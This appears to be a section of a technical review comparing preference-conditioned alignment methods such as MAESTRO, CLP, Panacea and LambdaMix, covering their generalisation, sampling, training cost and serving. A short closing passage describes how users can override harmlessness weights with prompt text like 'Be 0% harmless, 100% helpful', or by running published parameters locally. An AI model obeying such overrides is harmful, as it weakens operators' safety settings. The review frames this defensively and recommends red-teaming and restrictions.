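| Random set | Harmless, helpful: MOC | Harmless, helpful: Rewards-in-Context | Humorous, helpful: MOC | Humorous, helpful: Rewards-in-Context |
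|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 10.4 | 19.7 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 9.7 | 19.0 | 16.6 |

MOC also put every set in the right order, with a Kendall's tau of 1.00 for each. Rewards-in-Context scored between 0.6 and 1.0. If each set had five settings, which is consistent with these scores, Rewards-in-Context put 6 of 80 pairs in the wrong order.

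This is a fairly easy test of generalisation because no pair of weights can be more than 0.05 away from a training setting. The training settings also included both corners, so every valid preference lies between two of them. He and colleagues therefore describe the result as interpolation.

Rewards-in-Context trains on the scores of existing responses, not on preference weights, so it was trained on neither the eleven settings nor the random ones. Its lower hypervolumes show that MOC gives better trade-offs at the random weights, but not that MOC generalizes better to new weights. He and colleagues caution against comparing these hypervolumes with those from the training settings, so the perfect ordering is the best evidence that MOC's control carries over to new weights.

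LambdaMix is a harder test of parameter-level conditioning, because it trained mostly at or near (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random setting. Weights such as (0.8, 0.2) are 0.2 away from the nearest of the three fixed settings. Its scores still followed the weights with only one reversal on the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B. Its design helps because intermediate weights always produce intermediate parameters. A prompted model has to learn from examples that 37% lies between 30% and 40%, and MOC's results suggest that it can.

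### Panacea's claim about unseen preferences

Zhong and colleagues state that Panacea has a tighter generalisation bound than Rewarded Soups for preferences unseen in training. They argue this in words, without a formula. Panacea samples the whole simplex, so its error on unseen preferences should shrink as the number of samples grows. Rewarded Soups trains only at the corners, and a few corner solutions can't usefully bound the error between them.

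The part of the argument about Rewarded Soups agrees with the three-answer example, but the part about Panacea is weaker. More samples make the average result over the simplex a better guide to unseen weights, but the average can be good even when results are poor in a small region. The argument also assumes that training succeeds at the weights it samples. It gives a reason to expect Panacea to do better but doesn't guarantee that it will for an individual user.

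Zhong and colleagues also point to their test on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, in which most results from Rewarded Soups clustered in one corner of the reward space while Panacea's spread out. Their way of averaging the specialists may have caused much of the clustering. With three specialists at equal weights, each one's own correction to the starting model keeps only 1/27 of its strength instead of 1/3, so models at mixed weights would resemble the starting model and therefore one another. Panacea also did better on only one of the paper's two measures of even spacing, for which lower is better. Its sparsity was 48, compared with 212 for Rewarded Soups, but its spacing was 65.8, compared with 65.2.

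### Regions that training rarely samples

Most conditioned models draw their training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, and its concentration decides which users' preferences get the most practice. With two objectives, the shares are:

| Concentration | Draws with at least 90% on one objective | Draws between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
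| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Wang and colleagues trained CLP and a prompted model with concentrations of 0.3 and 1. CLP behaved much the same with both, while the prompted model's front changed considerably. In a larger test on Reddit posts, lower concentrations could make the models more steerable but sometimes made the front slightly worse. They recommend a concentration of 1 for CLP and warn that high values can make a model ignore the weights.

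CLP is probably robust because its formula is linear. If the copies learn to differ in a useful way between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula extends that difference to 0 and 1. A prompted model has no such rule for handling "100%" if that value rarely appeared in its training prompts.

No single concentration suits every task, as Gupta and colleagues had already found with MO-ODPO. Lee and colleagues trained prompted models with fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on Bai and colleagues' data. Of the three, 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed.

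### MAESTRO's adversary

Lee and colleagues argue that training on any fixed distribution of preference weights can reduce performance on a small group of preferences. Suppose 90% of the sampled weights fall in an easy region and 10% in a hard one. A change to the model that adds 1 to the weighted reward in the easy region and subtracts 1 in the hard region raises the average by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so ordinary training will make that change.

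MAESTRO lets an adversary choose the distribution. The model tries to maximise the average weighted reward, while the adversary adjusts the Dirichlet distribution to minimise it:

max over θ, min over α, of the average of w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ, with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here α contains one concentration per objective. Equal values favour neither objective, while α = (4, 1) puts 80% of the weight on the first objective on average. Each training iteration has four steps:

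1. Draw eight prompts, give each its own weights from the current distribution, and generate a response to each.
2. Compare each response's reward on each objective with the other seven. This gives a relative score between 0 and 1, so nobody has to know the range of the reward in advance. Combine the relative scores with the response's own weights to get R.
3. Update α.
4. Draw weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and train the model on them with PPO, using the ordinary weighted reward.

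The update to each concentration is

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η · gᵢ)

gᵢ = average over the eight responses of (R − R̄) · (log wᵢ − the expected value of log wᵢ)

R̄ is the average of R over the eight responses. The adversary's learning rate, η, is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. The expected value is computed exactly from the current Dirichlet distribution. If responses with a high weight on objective i tend to score badly, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ grows, so later draws give that objective more weight. Both concentrations grow if responses with balanced weights score badly, which moves the draws towards the centre, and shrink if those with extreme weights do, which moves the draws towards the extremes.

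This example uses two responses instead of eight to keep the arithmetic short, and starts with α = (1, 1). The response at weights (0.8, 0.2) has R = 0.4, and the one at (0.2, 0.8) has R = 0.6. The expected value of log wᵢ is −1, so g₁ is about −0.07 and g₂ is about 0.07. The update changes α to (1.007, 0.993), which raises the average weight on the first objective from 50% to about 50.3%. This change is small, but a run on BeaverTails has more than 400 updates.

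MAESTRO keeps each concentration between 0.001 and 100. The upper limit stops the adversary from concentrating all its draws on a single worst point, which could jump as the model improves. With both concentrations at 100, the middle 95% of draws still span about 0.43 to 0.57.

For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO matched the range of the best fixed distribution on the same data, with a better trade-off at every point. Its advantage was larger for humour and helpfulness, where none of the three fixed distributions covered the front well. However, all three were symmetric, while the adversary can favour one objective, so an asymmetric fixed distribution might have narrowed the gap.

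The adversary is meant to raise the weighted reward at the worst-served setting, but it did not always do so. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO scored 1.08 on this measure for humour and helpfulness, compared with 0.67 for Bone Soups, the next best method. On summaries, it scored −0.28, behind Bone Soups at −0.18. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reward model for summary quality with another, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at all weights. Specialist models trained for individual settings also hardly differed, so there was little trade-off for any sampling method to find.

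A low reward also doesn't necessarily mean that the user is poorly served. If a model can only choose between the earlier full answer (2, 9) and refusal (9, 1), even a perfect model earns 9 when all the weight is on one objective but only 5.5 at equal weights. The adversary would move training towards equal weights even though the model could not improve there. To target the weights where the model falls furthest below the best achievable reward, it would need that best reward for every setting. Lee and colleagues describe their update as a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

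The update doesn't require the weights to be in the prompt, so CLP or Panacea could also use it. Wang and colleagues leave automatic tuning of the distribution to future work, and Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting it to how quickly the model learns each objective. CLP would probably gain less than a prompted model because it depends less on the distribution.

### Requests outside the trained range

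Once training includes the corners, valid preference weights can't fall outside the trained range. Other kinds of request can.

Reward targets are the most likely to cause problems, because a target that suits one prompt may be unachievable for another. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* perhaps cannot combine high helpfulness with low verbosity. The same target would be reasonable for a question about the capital of France. A reward range computed over the whole dataset doesn't show which targets are achievable for a given prompt, and the model may respond unpredictably to one that isn't.

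Every direction vector has a best response, but the model may not have learned to produce it for directions it was not trained on. Directional Preference Alignment, for example, did not train on directions that weight brevity more than helpfulness, such as (0.5, −0.87).

With parameter-level conditioning, the formula accepts any numbers. Weights of (1.2, −0.2) move CLP's parameters past the harmlessness copy, along the line that starts at the helpfulness copy. The adjustable KL penalty can also go outside its training range. If the weakest penalty in training was 0.01, requesting 0.005 sets β to about −1, which doubles the distance between the selected parameters and their original values. This follows the theory for logits, but such a model never generated a response during training.

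Bone Soups has an optional extrapolation step of this kind. Lee and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the published code tunes it on validation data that overlaps with the training data. The step's benefit on unseen prompts is therefore uncertain.

### New objectives in the prompt

A prompt can name an objective that the model was not trained on. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, then tested it on humour and helpfulness by changing only the prefix. They also ran the reverse test. In both tests, the model covered most of a Pareto front, with a far wider range than the base model. They conclude that MAESTRO learns a general ability to act on a stated preference.

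The evidence supports a narrower conclusion because both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective was new in each test. The objectives also overlap in style, since the humour classifier rewards brief, casual replies and the helpfulness model rewards long, detailed ones. A model that had only learned to write less when the helpfulness percentage falls would still gain some humour points. A test with two new objectives would distinguish between these explanations.

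MOC would probably not transfer in this way, because a numbered label for a new objective means nothing before further training.

Parameter-level models such as CLP, LambdaMix and Panacea accept one weight per trained objective, so they cannot take a weight for humour until someone trains an adapter or column for it. A user could still ask for humour in the prompt, but the preference weights would not control it.

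### New reward models for the same objectives

Preference weights also have to work under measures other than the training reward model. When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with new reward models, MAESTRO still scored highest, and Rewards-in-Context scored well below the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to supervised training, but Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails under the training reward models, so the new reward models did not cause the whole gap. The methods that held up better included Panacea, MAESTRO and both ways of averaging specialists. Results in this test depended on whether a method used supervised training or reinforcement learning, rather than on whether it used the prompt or the parameters.

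Reinforcement learning does not protect against a faulty reward model. On Bai and colleagues' data, the training reward model had favoured refusals of innocent questions. Every method's results got worse on both objectives under the new scores when harmlessness had most of the weight.

### What adding an objective requires

For full control over a new objective, either route needs a reward model for it and more training. What has to change differs:

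- MAESTRO needs another percentage and description in its prompt, and MOC needs another label. Both then train the shared parameters again on the larger simplex.
- Rewards-in-Context has to score all its existing responses on the new objective, find the range of the new reward, and repeat its fine-tuning with the longer prompts.
- Rewarded Soups needs one more specialist, and the existing ones stay as they are.
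- CLP needs another copy of the selected parameters, and LambdaMix another adapter.
- Panacea needs one more column in U and in V, and one more diagonal entry, for every matrix it adapts.

Parameter-level methods may have an advantage when a developer adds an objective after training. For a third objective, CLP adds w₃S₃ to its weighted average, where S₃ is a new parameter copy that drops out when w₃ is 0. A developer could freeze everything else and train only S₃, and every earlier setting would behave exactly as before. Training a prompted model on a new objective changes parameters that all preferences share, so it can disturb settings that already worked. However, the frozen copies can't adapt to mixtures that include the new objective. Wang and colleagues trained all three copies together in their three-reward experiments, so their results don't show how well adding one later would work.

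Sampling also becomes harder on both routes as the number of objectives grows. When weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 1, the share of draws that put at least 90% of the weight on one objective falls from 20% with two objectives to 3% with three and 0.05% with five. A user who cares almost entirely about one objective then needs a setting that was rare in training, unless the developer samples such extreme weights more often, as Panacea does.

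## What does each cost to train, store and run?

In published tests with two objectives, training one conditioned model cost from half to slightly more than twice as much as training one specialist. Whether the model receives the preference weights through the prompt or the parameters explains little of that range. The choice matters more once the model is in use, because it affects how easily a server can change the preference weights, reuse earlier computation and handle users with different preference weights in the same batch.

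### Training time

Lee and colleagues timed six methods on the BeaverTails test of harmlessness and helpfulness, using A100 graphics processors (GPUs). The last column shows each total divided by 9.27 hours, the average for one specialist.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Cost in specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 | 0.97 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 | 2.00 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | At least 18.78 | 2.03 |
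| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.12 | 2.17 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 | 2.20 |
| Specialists at eleven settings | 11 | 101.94 | 11.00 |

MAESTRO takes about as long to train as one specialist because both make one pass through the data with PPO. MAESTRO's adversary also needs eight extra responses for every 64 that train the model, so it generates an eighth more responses in total. MAESTRO still finished slightly sooner than the average specialist, so differences of a few percent in this table probably mean little.

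Lee and colleagues attribute the higher training compute of Rewards-in-Context and Panacea to additional stages or epochs. Panacea's adapter adds only a few percent to the arithmetic in each matrix, so it can't explain a doubling. The table therefore shows that MAESTRO's training recipe uses little compute, but it doesn't show that conditioning through the prompt uses less than conditioning through the parameters.

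### Why the claimed savings vary

Yang and colleagues claim, from tests on older V100 GPUs, that Rewards-in-Context needs only about 10% of the GPU hours that specialists need. It took 153.2 GPU hours, compared with 1,477.1 for specialists at five settings and 622.7 for Rewarded Soups. The first stage of Rewards-in-Context took 54.0 hours, and each of its two online rounds added about 50.

The 10% depends on the number five. A developer who wanted only one balance would save about half, and one who wanted eleven would save about 95%. The table shows how the share changes in both sets of measurements:

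| Specialists in the comparison | Rewards-in-Context, Yang and colleagues | Rewards-in-Context, Lee and colleagues | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 217% | 97% |
| 5 | 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 11 | 5% | 20% | 9% |

The two columns for Rewards-in-Context also differ because the specialists took much longer to train in the 2024 test. Each one took 295 GPU hours, about 32 times as many as in Lee and colleagues' later test, whereas Rewards-in-Context took only about 8 times as many. Newer GPUs shortened the training time for both in the later test, and the rest of the difference probably comes from dataset size. Reinforcement learning made one pass through about 160,000 prompts in the 2024 test and 30,000 in the later one, but the first stage of Rewards-in-Context ran for 20,000 steps in both. Rewards-in-Context therefore seems to need the fewest GPU hours relative to the specialists when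 the dataset is large.

### Responses and training steps

Karouzos and Aletras counted training runs and generated responses instead of hours. These are their figures for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Training runs | Responses generated | Adapter parameters stored | Settings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Prompting | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| Averaging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
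| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

Every run had 500 updates with 64 responses each, so LambdaMix and prompting used the same number of training responses by design. The time per response may differ slightly, since LambdaMix runs two adapters and the prompted model reads an extra line. LambdaMix became much more steerable than the prompted model with the same amount of training.

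In the 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues, CLP needed 10,000 training steps to become steerable and prompting needed 60,000. Their main runs of 30,000 steps took eight hours on 16 Google TPU chips, including about three hours of evaluation. At that speed, excluding evaluation, 10,000 steps take about 1 hour 40 minutes and 60,000 take about 10 hours.

This sixfold gap may not hold for models with several billion parameters. At 32 prompts per step, 60,000 steps amount to 1.92 million responses. MAESTRO produced a wide front after about 30,000 responses, using a prompted model about 30 times as large. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so model size may not explain all of the difference.

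Prompting also makes it easier to vary the weights within a training batch. MAESTRO can give each of the 64 prompts in an update its own weights without extra computation, because the weights are only text. CLP has to average its copies again for each new set of weights, so Wang and colleagues drew one set per batch to save computation. LambdaMix also uses one set per update. Wang and colleagues used one set per batch for their prompted model too, to keep the comparison consistent, so that model did not have this advantage.

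### Storage

LambdaMix stores twice as many adapter parameters as the prompted model, but both amounts are small compared with the base model, Qwen3.5-9B. At two bytes per parameter, LambdaMix's adapters take about 26 MB and the prompted model's adapter takes 13 MB, while Qwen3.5-9B takes about 18 GB. Each further objective would add 13 MB to LambdaMix and nothing to the prompted model. With ten objectives, LambdaMix's adapters would still be less than 1% of the size of the base model.

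An adapter's rank can matter more than the route. For one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and two objectives, the methods store these amounts:

| Method | Rank | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model in LambdaMix's tests | 8 | 65,536 |
| Panacea | 10 | 81,929 |
| LambdaMix | 8 for each objective | 131,072 |
| MAESTRO | 64 | 524,288 |

CLP needs far more storage because it keeps complete copies of the parameters it conditions. Full CLP doubles the size of the model with two objectives and triples it with three. Attention-only CLP has about 20% of that overhead. Wang and colleagues copied the first 12 of 24 attention layers in their 770-million-parameter model, and those layers contain about 20% of its parameters. At that share, a 14 GB model with two objectives would grow to about 17 GB under attention-only CLP and to 28 GB under full CLP.

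### Changing the weights in one matrix

When a user changes their preference weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the computation needed depends on whether the server has merged the adapter, that is, added it into the original matrix. The figures below are for Panacea's adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with eight shared strengths and two that carry the preference weights. The unit of work is one multiplication followed by one addition.

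To merge the adapter, the server calculates the full correction UΣVᵀ and adds it to W₀. This takes about 168 million operations and rewrites all 16.8 million entries of the matrix. Afterwards, processing each token takes exactly as much computation as in the original model.

If the server leaves the adapter unmerged, it calculates

output = W₀x + U( Σ( Vᵀx ) )

and works through the second term from the inside out:

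1. Vᵀ reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to ten, in 40,960 operations.
2. Σ multiplies each of the ten by its strength.
3. U expands the result to 4,096 numbers again, in another 40,960 operations.

A change of preference then rewrites only two entries of Σ.

| | Merged | Unmerged |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers rewritten when the weights change | 16,777,216 | 2 |
| Operations for each token | 16,777,216 | 16,859,146 |

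The unmerged adapter adds 0.5% to the arithmetic for each token. Merging reduces the total number of operations once the model has processed about 2,000 tokens for a user at the same setting. It may save time sooner, because an unmerged adapter makes the GPU start extra small operations for every matrix, and these take up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

If the preference weights never change, merging the adapter into the model is the obvious choice, and Karouzos and Aletras note that LambdaMix allows it. A prompted model has the advantage that its adapter is the same for everyone and can stay merged while the preference weights in the prompt change.

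CLP, which has no small adapter to keep separate, averages its copies once at the start and then generates the response with a single model. In Wang and colleagues' tests of an adjustable KL penalty, CLP was about twice as fast as a method that runs two models and mixes their outputs at every token. PARM leaves the main model untouched but also runs a second model at every token, which similarly slows generation.

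### Users with different weights in one batch

A server processes requests in batches because reading a large matrix from memory takes time, and one read can serve the whole batch. A prompted model needs no changes to work this way, since every request uses the same parameters.

When the parameters are merged, two users with different weights need two different matrices. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), this leads to multiple copies of the model and missed chances to batch requests. Eleven merged copies of a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 154 GB. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that with unmerged adapters, all requests can share the multiplication by W₀, but each adapter still needs its own small multiplications.

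*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reviews several systems built for this problem. Punica combines the calculations for many different adapters into one GPU operation. S-LoRA keeps thousands of adapters in main memory and loads onto the GPU only those that the current requests need.

Even with such systems, variety is expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured the time that vLLM, a widely used serving program, took to generate one token for each of 256 requests:

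| Model | 8 different adapters | 128 different adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.91 ms | 48.82 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 35.72 ms | 80.04 ms |

Part of the slowdown was avoidable. The software reserved enough blocks of GPU work for each adapter to handle all 256 requests, so an adapter with ten requests received sixteen blocks when it needed only one. When Li and colleagues reserved only as many blocks for each adapter as the busiest one needed, the time spent on adapters fell by about 28% with 128 adapters.

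An operator would face this slowdown after preparing a separate adapter for each preference setting, which could mean 101 adapters for two objectives in whole percentages. Panacea and LambdaMix make that unnecessary, because their users differ only in the strengths. If each row of X belongs to one request, the server can calculate the whole batch as

Y = XW₀ᵀ + ( (XV) ⊙ S ) Uᵀ

where each row of S contains that request's ten strengths. All requests share U and V. For example, suppose Panacea's scale s is 0.1 and look only at the two numbers that the preference weights control:

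| User's weights | Strengths | Numbers from XV | After multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.08, 0.02) | (3, 5) | (0.24, 0.10) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.02, 0.08) | (2, 4) | (0.04, 0.32) |

One multiplication by Uᵀ then serves both users. The same approach works for LambdaMix if the server places LambdaMix's two adapters side by side and multiplies the first eight numbers by w₁ and the other eight by w₂. The number of different preferences in the batch would then hardly affect the speed. However, the multi-adapter calculation that Li and colleagues describe has one scaling factor per adapter, not one per request, so an operator would have to modify the serving software.

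A CLP server could run every copy of the conditioned matrices and mix their outputs for each request. With two objectives, this doubles the computation in those matrices, which is more acceptable for attention-only CLP than for full CLP.

### Prompt length and cached computation

Prompting takes up part of the context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. MAESTRO's percentages, instructions and two descriptions come to about 55 words, and Wang and colleagues' prefix was shorter. Either is negligible beside a long document but noticeably increases the computation needed to process a ten-word question.

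The position of the preference text in the prompt can matter more than its length. The attention layers calculate vectors for each token, and the server stores them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. A token's vectors depend on the model's parameters and on all the text before that token.

Suppose that a user changes the weights after a conversation of 10,000 tokens:

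- MAESTRO's percentages open the input, so changing them makes the stored vectors for everything that follows out of date. The server has to read the whole conversation again.
- Rewards-in-Context puts its targets after the question, and so does the prompted model in Karouzos and Aletras's tests. The server can keep the vectors for all the text before the targets or weights.
- In Panacea, LambdaMix and CLP, new weights change the parameters that produced the vectors, so the server has to read the conversation again.

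If many users share a long set of instructions, a server offering eleven preference settings would need to cache eleven versions of those instructions for MAESTRO or LambdaMix, but only one if the weights came after the instructions in the prompt.

A server could save time by keeping the old vectors anyway. LoRazor does something similar. It switches off an adapter partway through an answer, keeps the cache and finishes with the original model. Average accuracy fell by only 1.82 percentage points. Switching the adapter off while the model was reading the prompt caused much larger losses, which suggests that the cached prompt carries much of the adapter's effect. If preference adapters behave the same way, keeping the old cache would let part of the old preference influence the new answer.

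### Who can set the weights?

Lee and colleagues observe that a preference prefix "competes with more context" when prompts are longer. MAESTRO had its largest lead on BeaverTails, the dataset with the longer prompts, and they say training on the reward kept the prefix effective there. But they limited the text to 512 tokens, so this is weak evidence about conversations many thousands of tokens long.

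The user's text can also conflict with the operator's. If the operator's software inserts "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and the user then types "Be 0% harmless, 100% helpful", the model could follow either instruction. Software can remove obvious attempts, but users can phrase the same request in many other ways.

With parameter-level conditioning, the weights reach the server as numbers, separately from the conversation, so nothing a user types can change them unless the operator allows it. This suits cases where the user should not choose the weights. Zhong and colleagues give the example that children need extremely safe assistants, while chemists want helpfulness and already know the hazards. An operator could set the weights from a verified account, whereas anyone can claim to be a chemist in a prompt. Fixed weights keep a user from changing the balance directly, but the user can still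 persuade the model to give a harmful answer.

With either route, whoever controls the preference weights can make the model less cautious. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users who lower the weight on harmlessness may get more harmful responses. They recommend testing the available settings before deployment and restricting them where necessary. Wang and colleagues also call for vetting and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

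An operator who runs the model on a server can restrict its use simply by rejecting harmlessness weights below a minimum, such as 0.3. The operator would have to find a safe minimum by testing, because a weight doesn't measure risk and the same value can produce different behaviour in different models. If the developer publishes the parameters, users can avoid the restriction by running LambdaMix on their own computers and setting the harmlessness weight to zero.
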